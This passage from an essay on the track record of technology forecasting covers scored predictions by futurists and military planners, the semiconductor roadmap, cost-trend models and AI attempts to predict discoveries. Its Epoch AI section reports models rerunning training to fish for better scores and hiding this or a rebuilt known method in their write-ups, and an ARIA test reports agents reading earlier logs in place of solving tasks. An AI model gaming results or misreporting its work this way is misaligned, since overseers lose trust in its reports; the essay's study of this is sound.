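Mullins, who had worked on that study, later applied the same rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, so the steep decline did not reappear. But the rule allows larger errors at longer horizons. A 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still succeed, so similar success rates do not mean equally accurate dates. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded.

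Only 10 of the 61 forecasts from expert opinion in this sample succeeded, but nearly all 61 came from one 1964 RAND report. Some of the report's forecasts were hard to interpret. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

The highest score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 statements about 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements, with partial credit allowed, and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

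This does not show that military forecasters are twice as good as others. A technology counted if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally by 2020, however early it arrived. Kott and Perconti had also left out vague statements. Some of the remaining predictions nearly contradict each other. One source says that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others predict an airborne laser able to destroy enemy aircraft. Predictions about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. When a collection includes both a prediction and something close to its denial, one of them will usually count as a hit whatever happens.

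### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether to take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, so he asked Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for predicting correctly. Arb used only their non-fiction and collected about a third of it. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the scores for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The fourth column below is calculated from Arb's counts.

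| Writer | All predictions | About technology itself | About its effects on the economy or culture | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

All three writers did better on technology than on its effects, as Wise found for the older American predictions. Some samples are small, such as Asimov's 73%, which is 11 right out of 15. The percentages also leave out predictions that Arb scored as ambiguous or near misses, and counting these as failures would lower Asimov's total from 44% to 35%. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

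Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they express too much confidence. The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He scored the futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were definite enough to score. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

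Kurzweil is the only forecaster covered by both studies. His admirers had claimed 86% accuracy for a list of his predictions that Luu scored at 7%. Karnofsky relied on two volunteer projects that assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. The volunteers rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky called this record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that a "weakly true" prediction is false when read as written.

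Strictness can change a score a lot. Luu gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, but says that the lenient approach people often take with futurists would give him 7 or 8. Even two scorers using the same scale can differ. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had language models score an Asimov article using Arb's rules, and their scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out.

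But strictness alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 45% and 7%. The choice of people matters too, and Luu's futurists tended to predict sweeping change within a decade or two. He attributes their failures to a shallow understanding of their subjects and thinks deep knowledge made Yegge and Microsoft's leaders more accurate. This seems to contradict Wise on expertise, but Wise's comparison is probably better evidence, because Luu chose his accurate predictors from memory, knowing they had done well.

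We can't judge whether 45% is good without knowing how hard the predictions were, since a forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only what everybody expects. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists unknown difficulty, vague wording, and the lack of stated probabilities among the reasons we learn so little from such scoring. Arb asked its scorers to rate difficulty, but they had to guess decades later what would have seemed obvious when the predictions were made.

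### What a hit rate leaves out

All these scores start from the predictions and ask how many came true. They do not start from the inventions and ask how many somebody had predicted. The two questions need different measures:

precision = predictions that came true / predictions made,

coverage = important inventions that were predicted / important inventions that arrived.

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions and 50 come true, but they include only 5 of the period's 30 most important inventions. Precision is 50%, and coverage is 5/30, or about 17%. The other 45 correct predictions were of lesser inventions, such as better adhesives. A second forecaster makes 200 predictions and only 40 come true, but these include 18 of the 30 important inventions. Precision falls to 20% and coverage rises to 60%. Albright's method would rank the first forecaster far higher, but a government that wants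 to avoid surprises should prefer the second if it has the resources to investigate 160 predictions that fail.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study, like the rest of the field, has this gap. They regard a missed technology as being as serious as a false prediction, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy uses it. None of the rules above would have lowered the 1937 committee's score for omitting nuclear energy and computers.

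Measuring coverage requires a list of important inventions compiled without looking at the forecasts, and people will disagree about what belongs on it. One study that does count misses is Funk (2017), *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, which examined the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four of the picks had passed $10 billion in sales, while eight technologies the magazine had not picked had also become large businesses. If those twelve were the important ones, coverage was a third. But sales are a crude measure of importance, because a vaccine can matter enormously without selling much.

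Considering coverage also makes the 80% for computing harder to interpret. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argues that someone who had projected past progress forward in 1966 would have expected far more change than came in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. When a field moves faster than people expect, most of the innovations they list come true, and so do many they did not list. Kahn and Wiener's precision in computing could therefore be high partly because the field moved so fast, even if their coverage of it was poor. Albright's explanation may still be right, but the military forecasts support it only weakly, because they benefited from the same long boom in electronics.

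A single entry can have the same problem. One of the four that Albright's judges rated highest was "multiple applications for lasers", including measuring, cutting, welding and communication. Communication was a good prediction, since Rosenberg reports that Bell Labs' patent lawyers had at first refused to patent the laser because light had never been important to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first one to use lasers and optical fibres, in 1988, carried 40,000. The entry does not mention music players or printers, and it covers eye surgery only if surgery counts as cutting.

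### Naming a device or naming a function

None of these studies gives separate scores for forecasts that name a device and forecasts that name only a function. Kott and Perconti come closest, noting that a forecaster may mean a component, a complete system or a capability that some unspecified system would provide, but they give no separate results for the three.

The entries Albright rated highest and lowest offer weak evidence, and it does not favour functional forecasts. Three of the four lowest-rated entries, two about hibernation and one about cheap missile defence, left the method open. The fourth was about nuclear explosives. The four highest-rated entries were lasers, business computers, satellite broadcasting and cheap communication, which could all draw on devices that existed in 1967. Eight entries chosen for their extreme ratings prove little, and they do not compare forecasts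 of the same job. Hibernation is much harder to achieve than putting computers in offices.

A fair test would pair each forecast of a device with a forecast that something would perform the same function by the same date. For example, it would pair nuclear excavation with any equally cheap way of moving earth. Judges could then count how often the function arrived by a method the forecaster had not named, as happened with Hsu's Go machine. That share would be better evidence of P(U) than any of the hit rates.

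## The semiconductor roadmap and its entries with no known solution

Chip makers came close to running this test on themselves. For more than two decades they jointly published tables of the targets chips would have to meet over the next 15 years. They listed possible methods separately and coloured a target red when nobody knew how to meet it.

The tables grew out of **Moore's law**. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised this trend forecast to a doubling every two years, which implies a 32-fold increase in a decade.

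The US semiconductor industry wrote its first joint roadmap in 1992. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998 to form the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) explains that the planners assumed the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by about 25% a year, and that 839 experts worked out what this would require.

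White entries in the tables had a manufacturing solution that engineers were already refining, and yellow entries had a known one. Red entries had none, and the industry called them the "Red Brick Wall". In 2001 most of the red began within five years. Red could mean either that the experts expected the industry to reach the value, perhaps late, but didn't trust any method yet proposed, or that they expected nobody would ever reach it. A red entry therefore gave a date for reaching a value but no probability, and the planners warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation".

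### A red target and the insulator that met it

A transistor is a switch. Voltage on an electrode called the gate turns a current on or off in the silicon beneath it, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. For decades, engineers had made this layer from silicon dioxide, thinning it with each generation to keep the gate's control strong. By 2001 it was less than 2 nanometres (nm) thick, and electrons were leaking through it.

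For chips in battery-powered devices, the 2005 target was a layer that worked like 1.6 to 2.0 nm of silicon dioxide but leaked no more than a trillionth of an ampere per micrometre of gate. Silicon dioxide that thin leaks far more. According to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Front End Processes* (2001), the solution would have to be a material with a higher dielectric constant, κ, which measures how strongly an insulator passes on the gate's electric field. The planners coloured a leakage target red if only such a material could meet it. A layer of thickness *t* has the same electrical effect as a layer of silicon dioxide (κ = 3.9) of thickness

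*t* × 3.9 / κ.

A 5 nm layer with a κ of 20 has about the same capacitance as 1 nm of silicon dioxide, but far fewer electrons leak through it because it is thicker.

Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator in November 2007. It also replaced the silicon gates with two different metals and built the gates late in the process, so that heat from earlier steps would not damage them. All three ideas were on the 2001 chart of potential solutions, where hafnium oxide was one of at least nine candidate compounds, but the planners lacked evidence that any combination would be reliable enough to manufacture. They expected low-power chips to need the new insulator first, but it appeared in fast PC processors, and most phone chips did without it until about 2012.

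### A method missing from the list

Printing the circuit pattern was a better test of whether planners can allow for a method they have not listed. In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Engineers measure the fineness of the pattern by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest possible value is

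half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and *k*₁ depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Lenses working in air reached an NA of about 0.93. With light of 193 nm, the limit was therefore about 52 nm.

The 2001 edition of the ITRS roadmap called for 45 nm in 2010. Its lithography chapter, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001), described this as "beyond the capabilities of optical lithography" and listed six possible replacements, including extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), X-rays, and beams of electrons or ions.

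None of the six met the target. Memory makers reached 45 nm in about 2009 with the same 193 nm light by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion lithography. Water bends light more than air does and allows an NA of about 1.35, which lowers the limit to 36 nm. Immersion lithography was not on the 2001 chart, but *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (2003) included it as an option for 45 nm and moved the supposed end of optical lithography to 32 nm.

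Adding up the probabilities of the six listed replacements would have left out immersion, the method that worked. At least one planner, Harry Levinson, who chaired the US lithography group, had allowed for this. In January 2002 he wrote in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (Levinson, 2002) that a replacement would be needed at 45 nm "without some invention" that significantly changed optical lithography. The 2001 chart also had an entry called "Innovative Technology" for the 22 nm target, which is P(U) in an official planning document. Immersion was new to the roadmap, but microscope makers had put liquid under their lenses since the nineteenth century, and researchers had suggested doing the same for chips in the 1980s.

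The methods that the planners did name had a poor record. An early-2000s chart from NISTEP, Japan's science-policy institute, shows 157 nm light arriving from 2003, electron projection from 2006 and EUV from 2008. Chipmakers abandoned the first two, and EUV entered volume production only in 2018 and 2019. The delay was expensive but did not stop the trend, because chipmakers printed finer patterns by exposing each layer several times. Wurm and Neisser, of the industry research group SEMATECH, warned that the many exposures would make mask costs rise exponentially.

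### Where the roadmap failed

The same edition contained many other targets, and some of them failed badly.

| Target in the 2001 edition | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm half-pitch in memory chips | 2010 | Reached in about 2009 |
| 22 nm half-pitch in memory chips | 2016 | Reached at about that time |
| Processor gates 9 nm long | 2016 | Gates were still close to 20 nm |
| Silicon wafers 450 mm across | 2016 | Never entered volume production |
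| Processor clock speed of 28.8 GHz | 2016 | The fastest desktop chips ran at 4 to 5 GHz |

The roadmap's most important failure was its forecast of clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the forecasts as 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. The forecasts relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, the chip can run faster without getting hotter. Shrinking by a factor of 1.4 fits twice as many transistors into the same area and lets each one switch 1.4 times as fast, for the same total power.

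This **Dennard scaling** ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially. A chip's switching power is proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed.

With the voltage fixed, shrinking the transistors by another factor of 1.4 multiplies power by 2 × (1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 2. After three such steps, the chip would give off eight times as much heat from the same area. Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and processor makers turned to putting several slower processors on one chip.

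Moore's law continued, since it concerns the number of components, not their speed. In 2001, a forecaster who extended the trend in component count did well, while one who extended the trend in clock speed was wrong by a factor of about six, although the two trends had looked equally reliable.

### Cost as a random walk

To find out how reliable such lines usually are, one has to test many of them. The economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did so with the costs of products from transistors to beer (Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*). Their model ignores how anything works. If *y* is the natural logarithm of a product's cost, then

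*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + μ + *n*,

where μ is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. This is a random walk with drift. A bad year moves the whole future path, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended.

The forecaster estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Random shocks add τ*K*² to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, and this mistake repeats every year, which adds τ²*K*²/*m*. The standard error is therefore

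*K* √(τ + τ²/*m*).

With *K* = 0.2, *m* = 10 and τ = 10, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.2 × √20, or about 0.89. Since *y* is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4. The actual cost should be within that factor of the central forecast in roughly two cases out of three.

That is too optimistic. The formula treats each year's shock as independent, and the data strongly reject this, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond found that a correlation parameter of 0.63 matched the errors they observed. It raises the standard error in the example to about 1.19, a factor of 3.3. (Having to estimate *K* as well makes the range a little wider still.)

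| Years ahead | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

Suppose that a product costs $100 and that the logarithm of its cost has been falling by 0.1 a year, or roughly 10%. The central forecast for its cost in ten years is $37. With correlated shocks, the two-in-three range runs from $11 to $121, so the cost may not fall at all. Transistor costs fell much faster. Their logarithm dropped by 0.5 a year, with a *K* of 0.24, which implies a 148-fold fall in ten years, give or take a factor of about four. Even at the bad end of that range, costs fall 35-fold.

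Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts for past years using only the data available before them. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the correlated model implied, but progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

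They also forecast the future price of solar modules. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the method gives a central estimate of about 27 cents for 2024, with a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.28. The actual 2024 price was roughly 10 cents, which is within the range, but the central estimate was nearly three times the actual price.

### Why a trend can outlast its methods

One reason is averaging, which Gilfillan compared to insurance. Suppose that 100 projects each have a 20% chance of improving a chip's performance by 1% this year. The expected gain is 20%, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, so progress looks smooth. A single project with a 20% chance of doubling performance has the same expected gain, but an 80% chance of producing no gain. Averaging fails when the projects share an obstacle, as in the fog example. Efforts to raise clock speeds all depended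 on getting rid of heat, so they stalled together.

Effort can also rise when progress gets harder. The 2001 planners credited the industry's trends to large research budgets and noted that growing costs had pushed competitors into sharing research. If this spending sustains a trend, the trend should fail when the money runs out. Cost data cannot easily test this. Experience curves, an alternative to Farmer and Lafond's method, link cost to the total number of units ever made instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that they forecast only slightly better than that method, and that the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. When production grows steadily, the two methods are almost impossible to tell apart, so their past accuracy does not show that costs would keep falling if production stopped.

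The roadmap itself gave chipmakers a third advantage. A lens company gains little from finishing a new lens in 2009 if the masks and light-sensitive coatings for it arrive in 2013. The roadmap gave every supplier the same date, with production equipment due a year before the first chips and development equipment two or three years before. The planners also set the main targets from the top, partly to offset the specialists' caution. Companies that plan around such a forecast help make it come true. The forecast can even prove too slow, because every company wants to beat the schedule. The 1999 edition scheduled 130 nm for 2002, and Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry reached it a year early.

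Coordination would not have helped if every method had been physically impossible. It could bring the hafnium insulator to market sooner, but it could not stop transistors from leaking at low voltage.

### Trends that jumped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, went looking for trends that had broken upwards. It measured each **discontinuity** in years of earlier progress:

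size = (new value − value expected from the trend) / previous progress per year.

Grace (2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events each produced a jump worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, and the jumps remained after small changes in how the researchers drew the earlier trend. Five more produced jumps worth ten to a hundred years. Twelve of the 37 trends (about 32%) had at least one of the largest jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts another 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

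Some of these jumps came from switching to a new method, a kind of change that the chip industry absorbed smoothly. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, which AI Impacts (2015) estimated as 351 years of progress over earlier crossings. Argon flashes, a new kind of artificial light, represented about 1,000 years of progress.

The difference may be whether a new method can start as a small improvement on the old one. Immersion lithography could begin by printing slightly finer lines than the old machines did. But an aeroplane cannot cross the ocean only slightly faster than a ship, because it could not stay in the air at that speed, and a bomb that needs a critical mass of uranium cannot start out only slightly stronger than dynamite. This explanation is a conjecture, but forecasters can check whether a new method could work at all near the level of performance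 that the old one has reached.

About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, but the rate per decade is low because the trends cover long periods. If they averaged 150 years, a 32% chance of at least one large jump works out at about 2.5% per decade. This is probably still too high for a typical technology, because the sample favours jumps. AI Impacts (2019) began with around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many of them from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora.

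### Trends that people remember

The evidence for smooth trends has the opposite bias. People cite Moore's law because it lasted, but they seldom cite the speed of airliners, which rose for decades and then stopped in the 1960s, apart from Concorde.

Farmer and Lafond's test partly addresses this objection. They forecast from every possible starting year, so their results include the failed forecasts for series that changed direction. But they used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the 1973 oil crisis, which made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive.

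A rough correction shows how much this could matter. In the $100 example, the model with correlated shocks gives a 20% chance that the product will cost more in ten years than it does now. Suppose that there is also a 13-in-66 chance that it belongs with the technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, and that its cost has no real tendency to fall. In that case the chance of a higher cost is 50%. The overall figure becomes

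(53/66 × 20%) + (13/66 × 50%) ≈ 26%.

The correction is noticeable but does not make the trend useless. The correction would matter much more for transistors, where it would raise the chance of a higher cost after ten years from almost zero in the original model to about 10%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the trend itself ends, which can't be estimated from the random shocks of earlier years.

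## Machine attempts to name discoveries in advance

A trend forecast does not identify the method. Since 2019, several groups have tried to do so by giving a computer system only what people had published before a certain date and using it to predict what they would find next. If this worked well, a forecaster could add some methods to the list and so reduce P(U), the probability of methods on nobody's list.

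### Materials ranked from old abstracts

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory trained a program on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts, mostly about materials. The program learned to predict which words appear near one another, and in the process it gave each word a vector, a list of 200 numbers. Words used in similar surroundings got vectors that pointed in similar directions. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the similarity is

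cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way.

The team searched for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. It ranked compounds by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric" and kept only those that no abstract had yet linked to thermoelectrics. A compound could still rank high if it appeared near words for crystal structures or electrical properties that also appear near known thermoelectrics.

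To test the ranking, Tshitoyan's team trained 18 versions of the program, each on abstracts from before a different year between 2001 and 2018. Compounds in the top 50 were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen unstudied ones to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. Many random compounds are metals, which a chemist would have ruled out at once, so the fairer comparison is with compounds that have a band gap, which metals lack. Against those, the advantage was about threefold. Copper gallium telluride reached the top five in 2008, four years before researchers reported that it was a good thermoelectric.

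The test counted a compound as a hit if somebody studied it, whether or not it worked well. Researchers tend to study materials that resemble ones they already know, so the program may have partly predicted their habits. Chemists had also already named every candidate compound. The program could suggest which to test next, but it could not propose a compound absent from the abstracts or a new way of turning heat into electricity.

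### Links between existing concepts

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI research in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022; revised journal version 2023). They built a network of concepts, linking two concepts once a paper had used them together. Programs then had to predict which unlinked pairs later papers would link.

For pairs that at least three later papers linked, the best programs reached an AUC above 99%. AUC is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Because nearly all pairs stay unlinked, even a program with an AUC this high ranks many of them above the pairs that become linked. If 100 pairs in a million are going to be linked, an AUC of 99% means that about 10,000 of the others rank above each linked pair on average. A later study, *Forecasting high-impact research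 topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), tried to pick out the pairs that would have a large impact. Its neural network, trained on data from 2016, got an AUC of 94.8% on data from 2019.

A pair of concepts also gives very little information about an invention. Papers had joined "attention" and "translation" by 2015, two years before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the attention-based network design behind today's language models. Knowing that the two concepts were linked was not enough to build a transformer. A concept network also cannot include a node for a concept that nobody has named, so MacIntyre's problem with the wheel still fully applies.

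### Language models that may have read the answer

A language model can write new sentences, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of compounds or concepts. But it may have access to text about the discovery it is supposed to predict. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which scores machine-written research questions by whether scientists later pursued them, distinguishes two ways for answers to leak. The model can retrieve them during the test, which researchers can prevent by controlling the documents available to it. Its training text may also include material written after the test's cutoff date, so the answers may already be in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The protocol treats this second leak as an unsolved threat to declare and audit.

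Even a modest leak can look like foresight. On questions with two possible answers, a model that remembered 30% of the answers and guessed the rest would score

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%.

The best protection against leakage is to use unpublished results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a specially trained model could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). The model was right 77% of the time on published ideas that postdated its training data, and 63.6% of the time on new ideas that researchers had tested but not yet published. The drop might reflect leakage or harder questions, but the lower figure is safer. On the published ideas about language processing, the model scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing.

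*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used results that researchers had just posted, before search engines could index them. GPT-5 with web search predicted 79 scores from descriptions of the experiments, with an average error of 14.1 points. Guessing the average score every time gave an error of 25.5 points.

Other safeguards are weaker. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) removed the results from each paper and argued that a model could hardly have memorized thousands of comparisons between papers. It also reported good results on entries from 2024 onwards. But the Qwen3 models it trained came out in 2025 with no published training cutoff, so their training data could have included many of those papers. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) gives models only papers from before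 each monthly cutoff, across 52 topics, but warns that this does not rule out exposure to later papers during training.

Predicting which idea will succeed is much easier than coming up with it. *PreScience* (2026) comes closer to forecasting content by asking models to describe what a future paper will contribute. A grading program rates each description's similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.7 on papers from the last month before its training data ended and 5.6 on papers from the month after, which suggests that it was not simply reciting papers it had seen in training. However, the models received earlier work that the real paper built on, and they scored higher when they received more of it. A real forecaster would not know which earlier work an unwritten paper will build on.

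### Models that know only the past

In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed the stricter test of training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a general version, in which a committee would check that the training data contained nothing from after the discovery and the prompt contained no hints.

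Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarizes a report in Nature on the first attempts to have machines name discoveries in advance. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that classical physics could not explain. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and it could not develop the idea. Nick Levine and colleagues trained another model on text from before 1931, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and libraries introduce errors when they digitize them.

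*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses two checks for such leaks, based on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The first measures how improbable each event's description is under the model. This improbability should rise after the 1913 cutoff, and it does begin to rise around then. The second uses direct questions about the events, and a correct answer about something after 1913 reveals a leak.

Even with better filtering, researchers face a trade-off between making a model stronger and keeping later discoveries out of its training text. Models trained only on old text are small, because there is not much old text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the developers of one such model hope to collect a trillion tokens (word fragments), enough to match GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The models strong enough to have a chance of finding relativity have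 all been trained on text about it. The failures of Machina Mirabilis are therefore poor evidence about what a leading model could do with the same knowledge.

Disguising a discovery is an easier approach. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could pick which of two explanations of some findings reinterpreted the old theory. With the real names, it was right 87% of the time. When the experimenters replaced every name, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. Memory may explain only part of this drop. Two of the five episodes were constructed for the test, so the model presumably had no history to recall, yet its accuracy on those fell from 83% to 25%. The names may also have helped the model interpret the question.

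Artificial worlds avoid the problem, since nobody has published their laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends using such worlds alongside historical tests. If AI systems found the hidden laws of these worlds but still produced no comparable advance in real physics, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complicated or impossible to test. Answers can still leak in artificial worlds. When the British research agency ARIA (2026) ran agents in simulated worlds, some tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules.

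### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the most direct test of whether models can invent AI methods. It chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and asked models with no prior exposure to it to devise a method that was as good (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

SDPO further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, but a single score does not show where an attempt went wrong. SDPO shows the model feedback, such as an error message, and records how this changes the probability the model gives to each word of its attempt. It then trains the model to give those improved probabilities without the feedback.

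Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each, and no internet access. They did not have to reinvent SDPO, since any new technique with an equal gain would do. One can write an agent's result as

share of the human gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline).

On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%. But its method made training much slower, and the part of it that kept to the task reached only 15% over the same running time. Even that part seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Epoch put Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

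Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's did not mention its own.

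Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not disclose in its write-up. It also searched the starting code for the name. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it could have invented the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several bad results.

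The newer models' shortcomings are more informative than Astra's success. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Sol's 15% therefore reflects the difficulty of both having a good idea and getting it to work. If Sol could have reached only 60% with the paper's text (a hypothetical figure), its 15% would be a quarter of what it could have achieved when given the idea.

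The comparison also sets a high bar, because SDPO is a published success from a field whose failures mostly go unpublished. A typical human team with the same 3,000 hours would probably not have matched it either. Testing several such teams would show how far behind the models were. One target method is also not enough to estimate a rate of invention.

Models can already help choose which experiments to run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 AI experiments to test whether models could rank proposed changes before anyone tried them. Giving them lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rank correlation by 0.27. When a research agent could try only a fixed number of changes, the same lessons raised its best gain by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

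### Questions that somebody had already asked

That same autumn, AI produced mathematical results far beyond anything in Epoch's experiment. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

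Mathematicians had been making forecasts about this problem for a century. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled hearing David Hilbert tell an audience in Göttingen around 1920 that he hoped to see the Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. Hilbert said the youngest people present might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He understood all three problems but got their order backwards. The transcendence proof came by 1930, and Fermat's theorem was proved in the 1990s, when the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved.

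Mathematicians have also forecast which multiplication methods nobody would ever find. The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. Around 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better, and within about a week the student Anatoly Karatsuba found one that takes about *n*^1.585. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method takes about *n* log *n* steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast in 2019, confirming half of the conjecture after 48 years. Most experts believed the other half, that nothing faster existed, until 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps.

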